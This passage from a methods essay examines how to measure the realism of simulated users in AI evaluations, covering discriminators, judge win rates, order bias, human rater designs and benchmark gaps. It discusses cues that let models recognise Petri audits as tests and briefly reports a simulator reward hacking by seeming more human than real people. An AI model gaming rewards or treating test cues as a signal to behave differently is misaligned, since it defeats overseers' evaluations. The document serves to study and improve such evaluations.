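about 95% of the time. For 200 dialogues, the margin is 7 percentage points, so any accuracy up to about 57% is compatible with chance. It takes about 385 dialogues to distinguish 55% from chance and about 2,400 to distinguish 52%. An accuracy of 80% on 200 dialogues has an interval of roughly 74% to 86%, and the lower end implies a distance of only 0.49. These calculations assume independent dialogues. If several come from the same user or scenario, the researcher should compute the interval by resampling whole users or scenarios.

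Groups of real users are also easy to tell apart, so an accuracy well above chance doesn't by itself make the synthetic dialogues unusable. Suh and Chang's classifier distinguished matched WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations with 74.9% accuracy, which implies a distance of at least 0.5 between two sets of human messages. Their method even distinguished two releases of WildChat with 62.8% accuracy. The researcher should therefore train the same type of discriminator on two reference logs, with the same number of dialogues, and report that accuracy next to the one for synthetic dialogues.

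### When a discriminator fails

If a discriminator performs no better than chance, the two sets of dialogues may be similar, or the discriminator may be weak. Meshi and colleagues mixed their human conversations with dialogues from three simulators and asked a small Gemini model to identify which were human. With only a prompt, the model was right 57% of the time, little better than the 54% it would have scored by always answering "human". After fine-tuning on the full training set, the same model reached 99%.

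The differences were clear enough that a basic classifier using only the words and word pairs in a conversation was right 92% of the time. A researcher who relied on the prompted judge would have concluded that the simulators were nearly indistinguishable from people.

Training on one simulator also doesn't guarantee that a discriminator will recognise another. Meshi and colleagues trained a discriminator on human conversations and dialogues from a prompted simulator. It detected that simulator perfectly, but misclassified as human about 96% of the dialogues from a second simulator, which they had fine-tuned on human conversations. A discriminator trained on the fine-tuned simulator was 98% accurate on the prompted one. A discriminator therefore needs training examples from the simulator under test, and a good score on a cruder simulator doesn't show that it can detect a more realistic one.

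A discriminator's accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. In the three-way test of real logs, Suh and Chang obtained 65.3% accuracy with 400 training conversations per log and 72.5% with 40,000. If accuracy is still rising at the largest training size, the final figure underestimates how different the sets are.

Finally, a discriminator may fail because it is given too little of each dialogue. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) used sessions with Ash, a mental-health support chatbot, and had the discriminator classify each dialogue after every user message. Performance was measured by the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. For balanced sets with similar error rates on both sides, this is about 2 × BA − 1, the same quantity as the lower limit on the distance. For a simulator fine-tuned on real sessions, the correlation rose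 from 0.24 after the first message to 0.65 at turn 5 and 0.80 at turn 10.

Theory predicts this increase, since additional messages can only help an ideal discriminator. They seem to help human readers too. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that people find machine-written group discussions harder to identify when they are very short. If a drift test runs for 50 turns, running the discriminator on only the first five would make the simulated user look much more realistic than it is.

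### The realism win rate

A judge model can also compare two transcripts at once. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) paired each synthetic transcript with a series of real ones and asked the judge which was more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the synthetic transcript above the real one. It would be about 50% if the two kinds were indistinguishable.

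They preferred this to asking a judge to rate each transcript separately from 0 to 10. Those ratings clustered around a few values, and the judge sometimes confidently labelled a real coding session as a test. Win rates varied more smoothly, which made it easier to see whether a change to the simulator had helped. In their coding tests, using real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

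A win rate of 20% means that the judge is right in 80% of pairs, but this isn't equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 80%. A pair gives the judge two transcripts in which to find a clue. If the total variation distance is *t*, the two distributions share a portion of size 1 − *t*. With probability (1 − *t*)², both transcripts come from the shared portion, and even the best judge has to guess. The win rate *w* is then at least half of that probability, so

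$$t \ge 1 - \sqrt{2w} .$$

A win rate of 20% implies a distance of at least 0.37, compared with 0.6 for a balanced accuracy of 80%, so win rates and balanced accuracies aren't directly comparable.

The win rate also depends heavily on which real transcripts are used. Kissane and colleagues ran the comparison with two real transcripts in each pair and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged harmful WildChat conversations the least realistic and ordinary coding sessions the most, with conversations from users in vulnerable or unusual situations in between. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias. A synthetic dialogue about a personal crisis would therefore be at a disadvantage against real coding sessions, however lifelike the user, and should be compared with real crisis conversations instead. Their two sets of real transcripts contained only 25 and 30 conversations, so a few unusual ones could affect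 the result.

Kissane and colleagues told the judge that one transcript came from an evaluation designed to test the assistant. A judge could identify that transcript from the situation alone, without considering whether the user sounds like a person. For a drift test, asking which of two users is human would be more useful.

### More realistic messages in unrealistic conversations

In 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program used Petri, the auditing tool, to test whether lifelike messages are enough. They had a model briefly describe the first user message in each of many WildChat conversations. They then taught *base models*, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants, to write a message from such a description, either by training them on pairs of descriptions and messages or by putting many examples in the prompt.

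When given descriptions of 100 unseen WildChat messages, these generators fooled a judge far more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, an ordinary chat model, did. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports further evidence, measured on five collections of English text, that assistant training makes models worse at imitating people.

The researchers next gave Petri's auditor, the model that plays the user, access to one of the generators. The auditor could describe the message it needed, receive several versions and send one. The researchers ran ten audits of at most 30 turns for each of five scenarios about sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily). Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the results with 25 WildChat transcripts of users in vulnerable or unusual situations.

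The generator raised the realism win rate of the first message from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% expected of a real message, but it did not improve the win rate of whole transcripts.

To find out why, the researchers examined the judge's written reasoning and identified three common giveaways:

- The user behaved implausibly, for example by writing coherent, detailed prose in the middle of a supposed crisis.
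- The conversation had a tidy narrative arc, with the user escalating or probing the assistant in neat steps.
- The subject was harmful or sensitive, which suggested a test.

With the generator, the judge cited implausible user behaviour in 7% of cases instead of 21%, but it still often cited the other two reasons, a harmful subject and a tidy arc. When it mistook the real transcript for the test, it often cited a harmful subject but rarely a tidy arc or implausible behaviour. So the harmful subject partly reflects the judge's bias, while the tidy arc seems to be a real difference between synthetic and human conversations. However, a model's stated reasons are not always what determined its answer.

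The 1,250 comparisons came from only 50 audits, five scenarios and one judge model, even if the judge compared every audit with every real transcript. The result is still relevant to long drift tests, in which a simulated user often pursues one subject with steadily increasing intensity. To be more realistic, the simulated user would need to lose interest, digress or return to something more trivial, as people do, not just use better wording.

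### How much depends on the judge

The realism win rate depends partly on the order in which the judge sees the transcripts. In experiments in March and April 2026, Menon compared ten synthetic transcripts with ten from WildChat, showed every pair in both orders, and repeated each comparison three times. Both judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, tended to pick the transcript that came second. Moving the synthetic transcript from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5.

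The judges' explanations also changed with the order of the transcripts. Sonnet 4.5 described one transcript as carefully constructed when it came first, and as a record of genuine research work when it came second.

Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this bias. This should be standard practice, because an order effect of 30 points is larger than the 24-point improvement in the first messages of the Petri experiment, which used the same judge. That improvement can be interpreted only if both conditions had the same mix of orders.

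Averaging doesn't make the win rate reliable, though. Menon also had the judges rate each transcript separately from 0 to 10. No synthetic transcript had a higher average rating than any real one, so the ratings imply a win rate of 0%. When the judges compared the same transcripts in pairs, with the order balanced, the synthetic ones won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5.

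An ideal judge would do at least as well with a pair as with a single transcript, since it could rate both and compare the ratings. Sonnet 4.5 did much worse with pairs, so its high win rates reflect weak judging more than realistic dialogues. A researcher who saw only the 45% figure would have thought the transcripts were nearly perfect.

When rating transcripts separately, the judges may also have used length as a clue, because the WildChat transcripts were shorter than the synthetic ones even after Menon cut the latter to 75,000 characters. The study used only two judge models, both from Anthropic, and 20 transcripts in all. Given the false alarms that Kissane and colleagues found with single ratings, neither method is good enough on its own. The win rate is most useful for comparing versions of a simulator, with the same judge, the same real transcripts and both orders of presentation.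 It is a poor estimate of how easily the dialogues can be told apart.

### Training a simulator to fool the discriminator

If a discriminator can score realism, a researcher can train the simulated user to raise that score. The Anthropic Fellows researchers tried this with their message generator. They rewarded it for messages that a discriminator classified as real, and they updated both models after every batch. Training was unstable and never converged. They gave up quickly, partly because their other generators already worked well, so the failure is only weak evidence against the approach.

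The DIAL experiments had more success by training in separate rounds. Zhu and colleagues first train a discriminator on real sessions and sessions from the current simulator. If *p*ₜ is the probability it gives, after user message *t*, that the session is real, the message receives the score

$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}} .$$

A negative score means the message made the session look less real. For the messages with the lowest scores, the simulator writes eight alternatives, and the researchers train it to prefer the best alternative to the original. They then generate new sessions, train a new discriminator and start again.

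After three rounds, a new discriminator could still detect the simulated users, but much less reliably. At turn 10, the Matthews correlation was 0.34, down from 0.80 before the first round. At turn 5, it was 0.28, down from 0.65.

The simulator also became better at predicting how often 14 versions of the chatbot would make mistakes with real users. The correlation between simulated and real rates rose from 0.53 to 0.82 after two rounds, then fell to 0.78 after the third, although the third simulator was the hardest to detect. This is more encouraging than the search-click study, where detectability was almost unrelated to how good the predictions were. But with only 14 versions, the correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval is roughly 0 to 0.83 for the first and 0.51 to 0.94 for the second. The company that makes the chatbot did most of the research, and it can't share the sessions.

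A *Turing reward* does without a specially trained discriminator. Wang and colleagues show a judge model a user's earlier messages, the current conversation and two possible next messages, one by the real user and one by the simulator. The judge gives a score *s* from 1 (the real message is clearly the human one) to 7 (the simulated message is). The simulator receives

$$r = \frac{\min\{s, 5\} - 1}{6} .$$

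The cap of 5 removes any reward for seeming much more human than the actual human. In early experiments without the cap, the simulator learned to do this, an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure.

The simulator was trained with one judge model, Qwen3.5-397B, and tested with another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that it couldn't succeed merely by learning the first judge's preferences. The evaluation also had 360 people choose between real and simulated messages. They picked the simulated message 57% of the time in chatbot conversations and 50% of the time on Reddit, give or take about 5 points in each case. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time, so the chatbot result suggests that the simulator still exaggerated whatever makes a message seem human.

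The Reddit result may partly reflect the difficulty of the task, since the researchers say people found those examples harder to judge. On a subset of the examples, Sonnet 4.6 was at least as accurate as the majority of human readers in most comparisons. In both settings, the simulator added only one message to a real conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could sustain a believable dialogue for 30 turns.

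A simulator trained against a discriminator may learn to exploit whatever the discriminator misses. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* addresses this risk when it searches for instructions that make simulated users more human. It combines the discriminator's score with a second score that rewards simulated users for resembling real users and covering their full range of behaviour. However, both scores use the same 19 features, so neither can detect an oddity that those features don't capture. After training, researchers should measure realism with a new discriminator of a different type.

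### Petri's realism classifier

A judge can also intervene during the dialogue. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a prompted classifier that checks each of the auditor's turns. If the classifier flags a message or invented tool result as too implausible, the auditor has to rewrite it before the target model sees it.

The classifier should remove avoidable cues, such as inconsistent tool results, but leave those the test requires. Anthropic says that the boundary isn't always clear and that the classifier sometimes intervenes too often or too rarely.

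With the classifier alone, the rate at which Claude models showed signs of recognising the test fell by 37.2% (the median relative change). Rewriting the scenario instructions reduced it by 21.7%, and both measures together by 47.3%. These figures measure the target's suspicion, not how well a discriminator could separate the dialogues from real ones. A check at each turn may also miss a fault that develops gradually, since every message can be plausible even if the conversation as a whole is implausibly tidy. IT Brief reports that Anthropic has since moved Petri's development to Meridian Labs, and that a new add-on called Dish also aims to improve realism.

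### Confounds to check

A discriminator can tell synthetic dialogues from real ones by differences that have nothing to do with the simulated user. The researcher can remove the following differences one at a time, retrain the discriminator and see how far its accuracy falls.

| Confound | How it can affect the result | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Public sessions are usually much shorter than drift tests. Kissane and colleagues saw a judge cite length when it had to find one test among many real chats. | Match the number of turns. Also report the accuracy of a classifier that sees only turn and word counts. |
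| Formatting | Logs may contain placeholders for removed names. Restoring such markers raised Suh and Chang's three-way accuracy from 72.5% to 78.7%. | Run both sets through the same cleaning program, then read a sample for remaining traces. |
| Age of the assistant model | Old replies identify the real log, and users react differently to worse answers. | Hide the replies. If possible, use recent logs or let the simulated user talk to the model in the logs. |
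| Truncation | A dialogue that stops at a turn limit has no natural ending. Cutting a transcript can also remove a giveaway and make it look more realistic, which Menon checked for by hand. | Apply the same cutting rule to both sets and compare only sections that both contain. |
| Subject matter | Judges may take a harmful or distressing subject as evidence of a test, even in real conversations. | Match subjects closely and run the same judge on pairs of real transcripts. |

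## Asking people to judge realism

Human judges can show whether synthetic dialogues seem real to people, whether or not a discriminator can tell them from real ones. Judges can rate each dialogue's realism on a scale, pick the real dialogue from a pair, or label dialogues from a mixed set as real or synthetic, one at a time.

### Rating dialogues on a scale

A rating measures how plausible a dialogue seems. In *AgentClinic*, a benchmark in which models play both doctor and patient, three clinicians read 20 simulated consultations and rated the patient's realism 6.7 out of 10 on average. They complained that the patient was wordy and repeated the doctor's questions. Such comments help improve a simulator, but the score is hard to interpret because the clinicians rated no real consultations, which might have scored higher or lower.

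Raters also need to know what each number means. *SIMAX* (2026), a system for simulating consultations, defines every point of its five-point scale. A 3 for clinical realism means that the dialogue is medically correct but sounds like a student reading a textbook, and a 5 means that it captures an experienced clinician's shorthand and reasoning. In *VeriSim* (2026), raters instead report how much they agree with statements, such as that the patient's responses were humanlike and natural. A scale like *SIMAX*'s for chatbot users would have to describe ordinary people, including those who type "doesnt work" three times and leave.

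Narrow questions are easier to answer consistently. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians read 32 simulated consultations and decided, for each patient turn, whether a real patient could plausibly have said it. They judged 93.8% of turns plausible, with almost perfect agreement (Cohen's κ of 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A high plausibility score doesn't show that such turns are as common in the simulations as in real consultations.

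Gholami and colleagues applied a quality scale to both simulated users and human-written text, and the simulated users scored higher. A model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the user's side of each dialogue from 0 to 1 on seven qualities. Simulated users averaged 0.851. Human-written dialogues from API-Bank, a collection for testing tool use, averaged 0.772, even after the researchers removed 54 one-line items. The gap was wider for realism alone (0.766 for simulated users against 0.610 for human-written dialogues).

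The researchers don't conclude that their simulated users are more human. The simulated dialogues usually had more turns and follow-up questions, which raise scores on the scale, while the human-written ones were often short and read like benchmark snippets. The assistants and tools also differed. The two groups scored almost the same on clarity and awareness of context, the qualities that depend least on length. API-Bank isn't a deployment log, so the comparison can't show how real users would score.

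The scale also failed to penalise vagueness, because a user who never mentions anything specific can't get the specifics wrong. In a separate comparison, users played by GPT-4o-mini scored 0.858 and users played by Qwen3-32B scored 0.862, although the GPT-4o-mini users mentioned about half as many specifics, such as names or identifiers (0.98 per message against 1.98).

Human raters might reward the same qualities. A rating study should therefore include unlabelled real dialogues and report the difference between the average ratings for real and synthetic dialogues, which also cancels any general leniency. Raters need to know the field if they are rating medical or other specialist content.

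Researchers usually measure agreement on numerical ratings with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree exactly. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026), two experts counted invented facts, omissions and needless repetitions in 21 dialogues with simulated patients. The correlations were between 0.77 and 0.81. Counting specific faults is probably more reliable than giving a general impression, but it misses faults that aren't on the list.

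### Choosing the real one of a pair

In a paired test, the rater sees a real and a synthetic dialogue on the same subject and decides which is real. This measures whether people notice a difference when comparing the two directly. Researchers should tell raters that exactly one is real and allow no ties. Raters should be familiar with the kind of conversation they are judging. A general tendency to answer "real" can't affect the result, but a preference for the first or second position can, so researchers should balance the order, as they do for model judges. They should report the share of correct choices with an interval, how often raters chose each position, and how often different raters agreed on the same pair.

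The wording of the question matters. Gholami and colleagues also had people compare 120 pairs of messages blind, each pair containing a simulated user's original message and the model's revision of it, and judge which was *better*. They preferred the revision in 63.3% of pairs (95% interval 54.2% to 71.7%), with no sign of a position preference.

Revised messages began by acknowledging what the assistant had just said more often than the originals did (43.3% against 20.0%). In the 46 pairs where only one message did so, that message won 41 times. The researchers consider this a real fix, because many of the originals had ignored the assistant's reply. However, most people in the planning study by Wang, Geng and colleagues gave the assistant no feedback, so a message can be better and also less typical of real users.

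Ties and uncertain raters make agreement hard to interpret. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared two simulated patients in 41 dialogues that differed only in the last reply. They preferred the new simulator in 46.3% of cases and the old one in 24.4%, and rated the rest as comparable. Agreement was close to chance, at 0.06 on AC1, a measure similar to κ. It rose to 0.48 when only definite judgments within the physicians' areas of confidence were counted. The researchers take this as a sign that the physicians lacked specialist knowledge rather than disagreed about realism. That may be right, but excluding the uncertain judgments also excludes many of the hard cases. At least two of the three physicians agreed in 70% of cases, which is below the 78% expected if each had chosen at random among the three answers.

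Accuracy on pairs is usually higher than accuracy on single dialogues. If raters' impressions of real and synthetic dialogues follow normal distributions with the same spread, the two are related by

$$A_{\text{pair}} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{single}})\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *A*<sub>single</sub> is the accuracy of an unbiased rater. An accuracy of 60% on single dialogues corresponds to 64% on pairs, and 70% corresponds to 77%.

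### Classifying single dialogues

In the third design, raters see one dialogue at a time from a mixed set and label it real or synthetic. This measures whether a dialogue passes as real when shown alone. The raters should know what share of the set is real, because otherwise each will guess a different share.

Let *r* be the share of real dialogues that raters label correctly and *s* the share of synthetic dialogues that they label correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and with equal numbers of each,

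$$ \text{bias towards "real"} = \frac{r-s}{2} .$$

The bias is the amount by which the share of "real" answers exceeds one half.

Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues showed 50 psychology students 20 items, half with patients played by GPT-4o and half with human patients. The students correctly identified 81.2% of the human patients and 42% of the simulated ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 61.6% and a bias of 19.6 percentage points toward answering "human". They took the other 58% of the simulated patients for humans, so the simulated patients still passed as human less often than the real ones did, even though 42% is below chance.

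Half of the students received a written hint that computers tend to be more formal, avoid fillers such as "um" and sometimes give longer answers. Accuracy was 55.0% without the hint and 68.3% with it. Most of the improvement was on simulated patients (from 32.2% to 51.7%). A near-chance result can therefore depend on how little the raters know about machine writing, so researchers should publish the instructions with the accuracy. This hint would probably be less useful for chatbot logs, since people seldom type "um". Resident doctors played the human patients, so neither set contained real patients.

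Raw agreement is misleading when raters are biased toward one answer. Two people who answer "real" 80% of the time at random will agree on 68% of dialogues. Chance-corrected measures such as κ, or Krippendorff's alpha when different people rate different dialogues, correct for this. If agreement is low and accuracy is near chance, raters are probably guessing, as they should when they can't tell the dialogues apart, so low agreement isn't necessarily a fault in this design. High agreement with near-chance accuracy is more worrying, because it suggests raters share a wrong idea of how real users write.

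### The patient-chatbot study

In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot, then built a patient simulator with separate components for clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style. Fifteen graders tried to tell simulated conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time.

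The study's abstract calls the 15 people "human graders" and does not call them clinicians. Its 1,164 clinician-graded cases come from a different experiment, which tested how well four models judged the urgency of a patient's condition. The abstract does not give a confidence interval for the 55%, the number of judgments, or the length of the conversations. If each grader had judged 20 conversations, the interval would be about 49% to 61%, which includes chance. With 100 conversations each, it would be about 52.5% to 57.5%. Both calculations treat the judgments as independent, so the true intervals would be wider.

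A result of 55% shows that these graders found few cues they could use. If it is a balanced accuracy, the total variation distance between the two sets is at least 0.10. The distance could be larger, because a better judge might find more cues, as a fine-tuned model did in the shopping conversations of Meshi and colleagues.

The 55% also doesn't show that the mix of simulated patients is right. Matos and colleagues found that communication style can significantly change the urgency a model assigns. A simulator that produced too many articulate patients could give the wrong average result, even if every conversation passed as real. Symptom checks are also probably much shorter than the sessions in a long drift test.

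### People compared with judge models

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine judges on 557 pairs of conversations. In the original experiment, a person chatted for five minutes with two partners, one human and one machine, and then decided which was human. The researchers later gave the transcripts to models to judge.

| Judge | All pairs | Machine without a persona | Machine with a persona |
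|---|---|---|---|
| Human, live | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPTZero | 89.4% | No figure found | No figure found |

GPTZero, a commercial detector, relies on statistical patterns in text. Its accuracy stayed about the same when the machine had a persona, but fell to 59% on Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Both language models in the table recognised Eliza every time. Several smaller models did no better than chance, so a model isn't necessarily a better judge than a person.

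When the machine used the persona of an introverted, nerdy college student who was into internet culture, people chose it as the human in about 60% of cases. The persona seems to have fitted a fixed idea people had of how a human sounds online.

The comparison between human and model judges is uneven. The human judges could ask their own questions but had only five minutes for two conversations, while the models read finished transcripts. The best judge models were also newer than the machines they were judging and may have seen those machines' output during training.

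In these conversations, one participant was trying to expose a machine, often with trick questions, while the other was trying to seem human. Assistant users ask for help, paste in documents and rarely have to prove they are human. The transcripts may therefore contain more clues about whether a participant is a machine than ordinary sessions do. The conversations also lasted only five minutes, which is too short to show how a simulated user behaves late in a long session.

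Hager and colleagues found no simple relation between a conversation's length and the judges' accuracy, although they had few of the longest conversations. But in the mental-health experiments of Zhu and colleagues, a trained discriminator became much more accurate as it saw more messages. People may not be using the evidence that additional turns provide.

### Difficulties with long dialogues

At typical message lengths, a 100-turn dialogue has roughly 43,000 words and would take about three hours to read. Tired raters may skim and answer "real" by default, which makes synthetic dialogues look more realistic than they are. Researchers should randomise the order, compare each rater's early and late accuracy, and record the time per item, as Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues did.

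Excerpts give people less to read but can hide what makes a dialogue unrealistic. Five turns from the middle won't reveal the tidy narrative arc that judge models found in synthetic transcripts. It is better to show several excerpts, taken from the same positions in real and synthetic dialogues. Summaries of the missing parts are risky because the model that writes them may make a messy conversation look tidy.

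Some faults show only when many dialogues are compared, because each one can be plausible by itself. *The Average Patient* (2026) tested 17 models playing psychiatric patients. Among patients with the same total score on a questionnaire, the simulated ones varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents, often reporting nearly every symptom at a middling level.

Raters can detect such faults if they judge batches of dialogues. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of synthetic users and 25% of real users thank the assistant. A rater who uses only this cue can reach a balanced accuracy of 67.5% on single dialogues. A rater who judges batches of ten dialogues from the same source, and calls a batch synthetic if at least five users say thank you, would reach a balanced accuracy of about 88%.

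Raters may also be wrong about how people write to chatbots. Bartsch (2026), in *Study Reveals Dangerous Flaw in AI Symptom Checkers*, describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote symptom reports, believing that either a doctor or a chatbot would read them. Reports for the chatbot were shorter (an average of 228.7 characters, against 255.6) and less useful for judging urgency. The difference in length is modest, and most participants described symptoms they had been asked to imagine. Even so, a clinician who expects people to write to a chatbot as they would to a doctor could mistake a real user's terse messages for a bad simulation.

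Showing raters some labelled real sessions before the test should help, but labelled synthetic examples teach them one simulator's habits. A study that uses synthetic examples should report accuracy with and without this training.

### A protocol for a small team

More dialogues are usually worth more than more raters. Let *N* be the total number of judgments, *k* the number per dialogue and *m* the number per rater. Near chance, the 95% margin for accuracy is

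$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{N}\bigl[1+(k-1)a+(m-1)b\bigr]} .$$

*a* is the correlation between two raters' correctness on the same dialogue, and *b* is the correlation between one rater's correctness on two dialogues. The table assumes *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.02. A team should replace these values with estimates from its own pilot.

| Raters | Dialogues | Judgments per rater | Total judgments | Margin in percentage points |
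|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 1,000 | ±10.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 200 | ±8.7 |
| 20 | 200 | 30 | 600 | ±5.6 |
| 40 | 400 | 30 | 1,200 | ±4.0 |

The first row has the same numbers of raters and items as the study by Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues. Under these assumptions, 200 judgments spread over 100 dialogues are more informative than 1,000 judgments of 20 dialogues.

*Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models* (Cook et al., 2025) also found that variation in the model's performance limited the reproducibility of scores more than differences between raters did. The study's 60 conversations came from variations on two topics, cough and diabetes. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) warns against counting them as 60 independently written patients.

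For a small team, the third row is a reasonable compromise:

1. Select 100 real and 100 synthetic dialogues, matched on subject and number of turns, with no user or scenario appearing twice. Remove personal details and check that the terms of the logs allow raters to read them.
2. From each dialogue, show five user messages from the beginning, five from the middle and five from the end. Hide the assistant's replies if the two sets come from different assistants.
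3. Recruit 20 people who use chatbots for similar purposes. They needn't be AI experts, since knowledge of language models had no consistent relation to accuracy in the experiment behind Inverse Turing Bench. Show them five labelled real examples that aren't part of the test.
4. Give each rater 15 real and 15 synthetic dialogues in random order, over two sittings, and say that half are real. Ask for a label, a confidence rating and a short reason. Three people should judge each dialogue. At three minutes per dialogue, this takes each rater an hour and a half.
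5. Afterwards, show each rater ten new real opening messages and ten new synthetic ones as two separate batches, and ask which batch is synthetic. Use different messages for every rater. If 15 or more of the 20 raters are right, guessing is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce such a result only about 2% of the time.
6. Report accuracy separately for real and synthetic dialogues, along with balanced accuracy, bias and chance-corrected agreement. Calculate the interval by resampling both raters and dialogues.

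The team should decide in advance the highest accuracy it would accept. If the limit is 60%, a result of 52% with a margin of 5.6 points would meet it, because the upper end of the interval is 57.6%. The same result couldn't rule out a true accuracy of 55%. Ruling that out would require a margin below 3 points, which takes about 71 raters and 710 dialogues under the same assumptions.

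## Checking whether lower realism changes the measured result

A discriminator or a human judge can establish that simulated users differ from real ones, but not whether the difference changes the conclusion about the target model. To test that, a researcher changes the user, keeps the target model, tasks and scoring the same, and compares the results. Most such comparisons measure task success or misconduct, not persona drift. They show how large the effect of an unrealistic user can be and that it can go in either direction, but researchers can't use them to calculate a correction for drift.

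### People in place of the simulated user

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) made this comparison with τ-bench, a benchmark in which the target model is a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop. The target can look up and change records in a database and has to follow the company's rules. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the expected state. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customer instead, in three groups that each covered all 165 tasks. They also ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users. GPT-5.2 was the target model throughout.

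The target succeeded in 63.6% of about 495 conversations with people, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points. It did better with most general-purpose simulated users, and the highest rate was 77.8%. That rate is probably partly due to luck, since it is the highest of many.

The simulated customers were easier to serve. A typical one gave a full name, an email address and an order number at once, whereas a person might mention a return and wait for questions. Among people's messages, 29.0% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o switched to a different approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people, who were more likely to complain. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users put the target in "easy mode". This could plausibly explain the higher success rates, but the researchers didn't vary these behaviours one at a time,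 so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered.

With each of the four simulators trained to behave like users or to sound human, including UserLM and HumanLM, the target instead succeeded less often than with people. The researchers think these models were too weak to follow a complicated role, and UserLM sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. A lower success rate therefore doesn't prove that a simulated user is more realistic. In a drift test, a confused simulated user might similarly provoke odd replies that a judge would count as drift.

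Scoring can also add errors. Of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, people considered 70.6% successful. When GPT-5.1 filled in the customers' questionnaire, it rated the assistant's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the rating scale. A researcher who lets the simulated user also judge the target's character would combine an unrealistic user with a lenient judge.

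### Errors in both directions

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used the shop tasks from the same benchmark, with GPT-4o as the target. It first changed only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o's success rate across all 115 tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of almost 9 points. The results for these two models varied by more than 3 points between runs, so chance may account for part of the difference. The benchmark may also have been in Sonnet 4.5's training data.

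For the comparison with people, the researchers selected 18 tasks by difficulty. They had run each task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent, and they took three tasks from each of six levels, from no successes to five out of five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then completed four tasks each. The *calibration error* is the average gap between the two success rates,

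$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_i w_i\,\bigl|s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\bigr| ,$$

where *s*ᵢ is the success rate at difficulty level *i* and *w*ᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations.

For participants in the United States, the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. With people, the target succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded with a simulated customer 60% of the time.

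Part of this pattern may be regression to the mean. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks were probably placed in the hardest level by chance. Those tasks would have looked easier in any repeat, even with the same simulated customer. A new set of simulated runs on the 18 tasks would show how much of the gap is due to real users.

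The overall success rate with people in the United States was 45.2%. The simulated average on the same 18 tasks is 50% by construction, because they include equal numbers of tasks with simulated success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The two averages differ by only about 5 points, although the typical gap at a single level was 15 points, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled. The 45.2% is not comparable with the 67% to 76% on the full benchmark, because the 18 tasks are harder on average.

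| Participants | Success rate with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
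| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the average success rate was almost exactly the simulated 50%. The calibration error for this group was still 11.7 points, so checking only the average would have made the simulated customer look nearly perfect when it was not. Speakers of African American Vernacular English had a clearly lower success rate, and the difference was largest among older people, although that group had only 22 participants. Success rates in the three other countries did not differ significantly from those of young Americans.

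The calibration errors of the smaller groups are less certain than they look. The formula adds up absolute gaps, so chance alone makes the error greater than zero. With about 160 conversations per group, spread over six levels, samples from two identical populations would show an error of roughly 7 points.

### How the two results fit together

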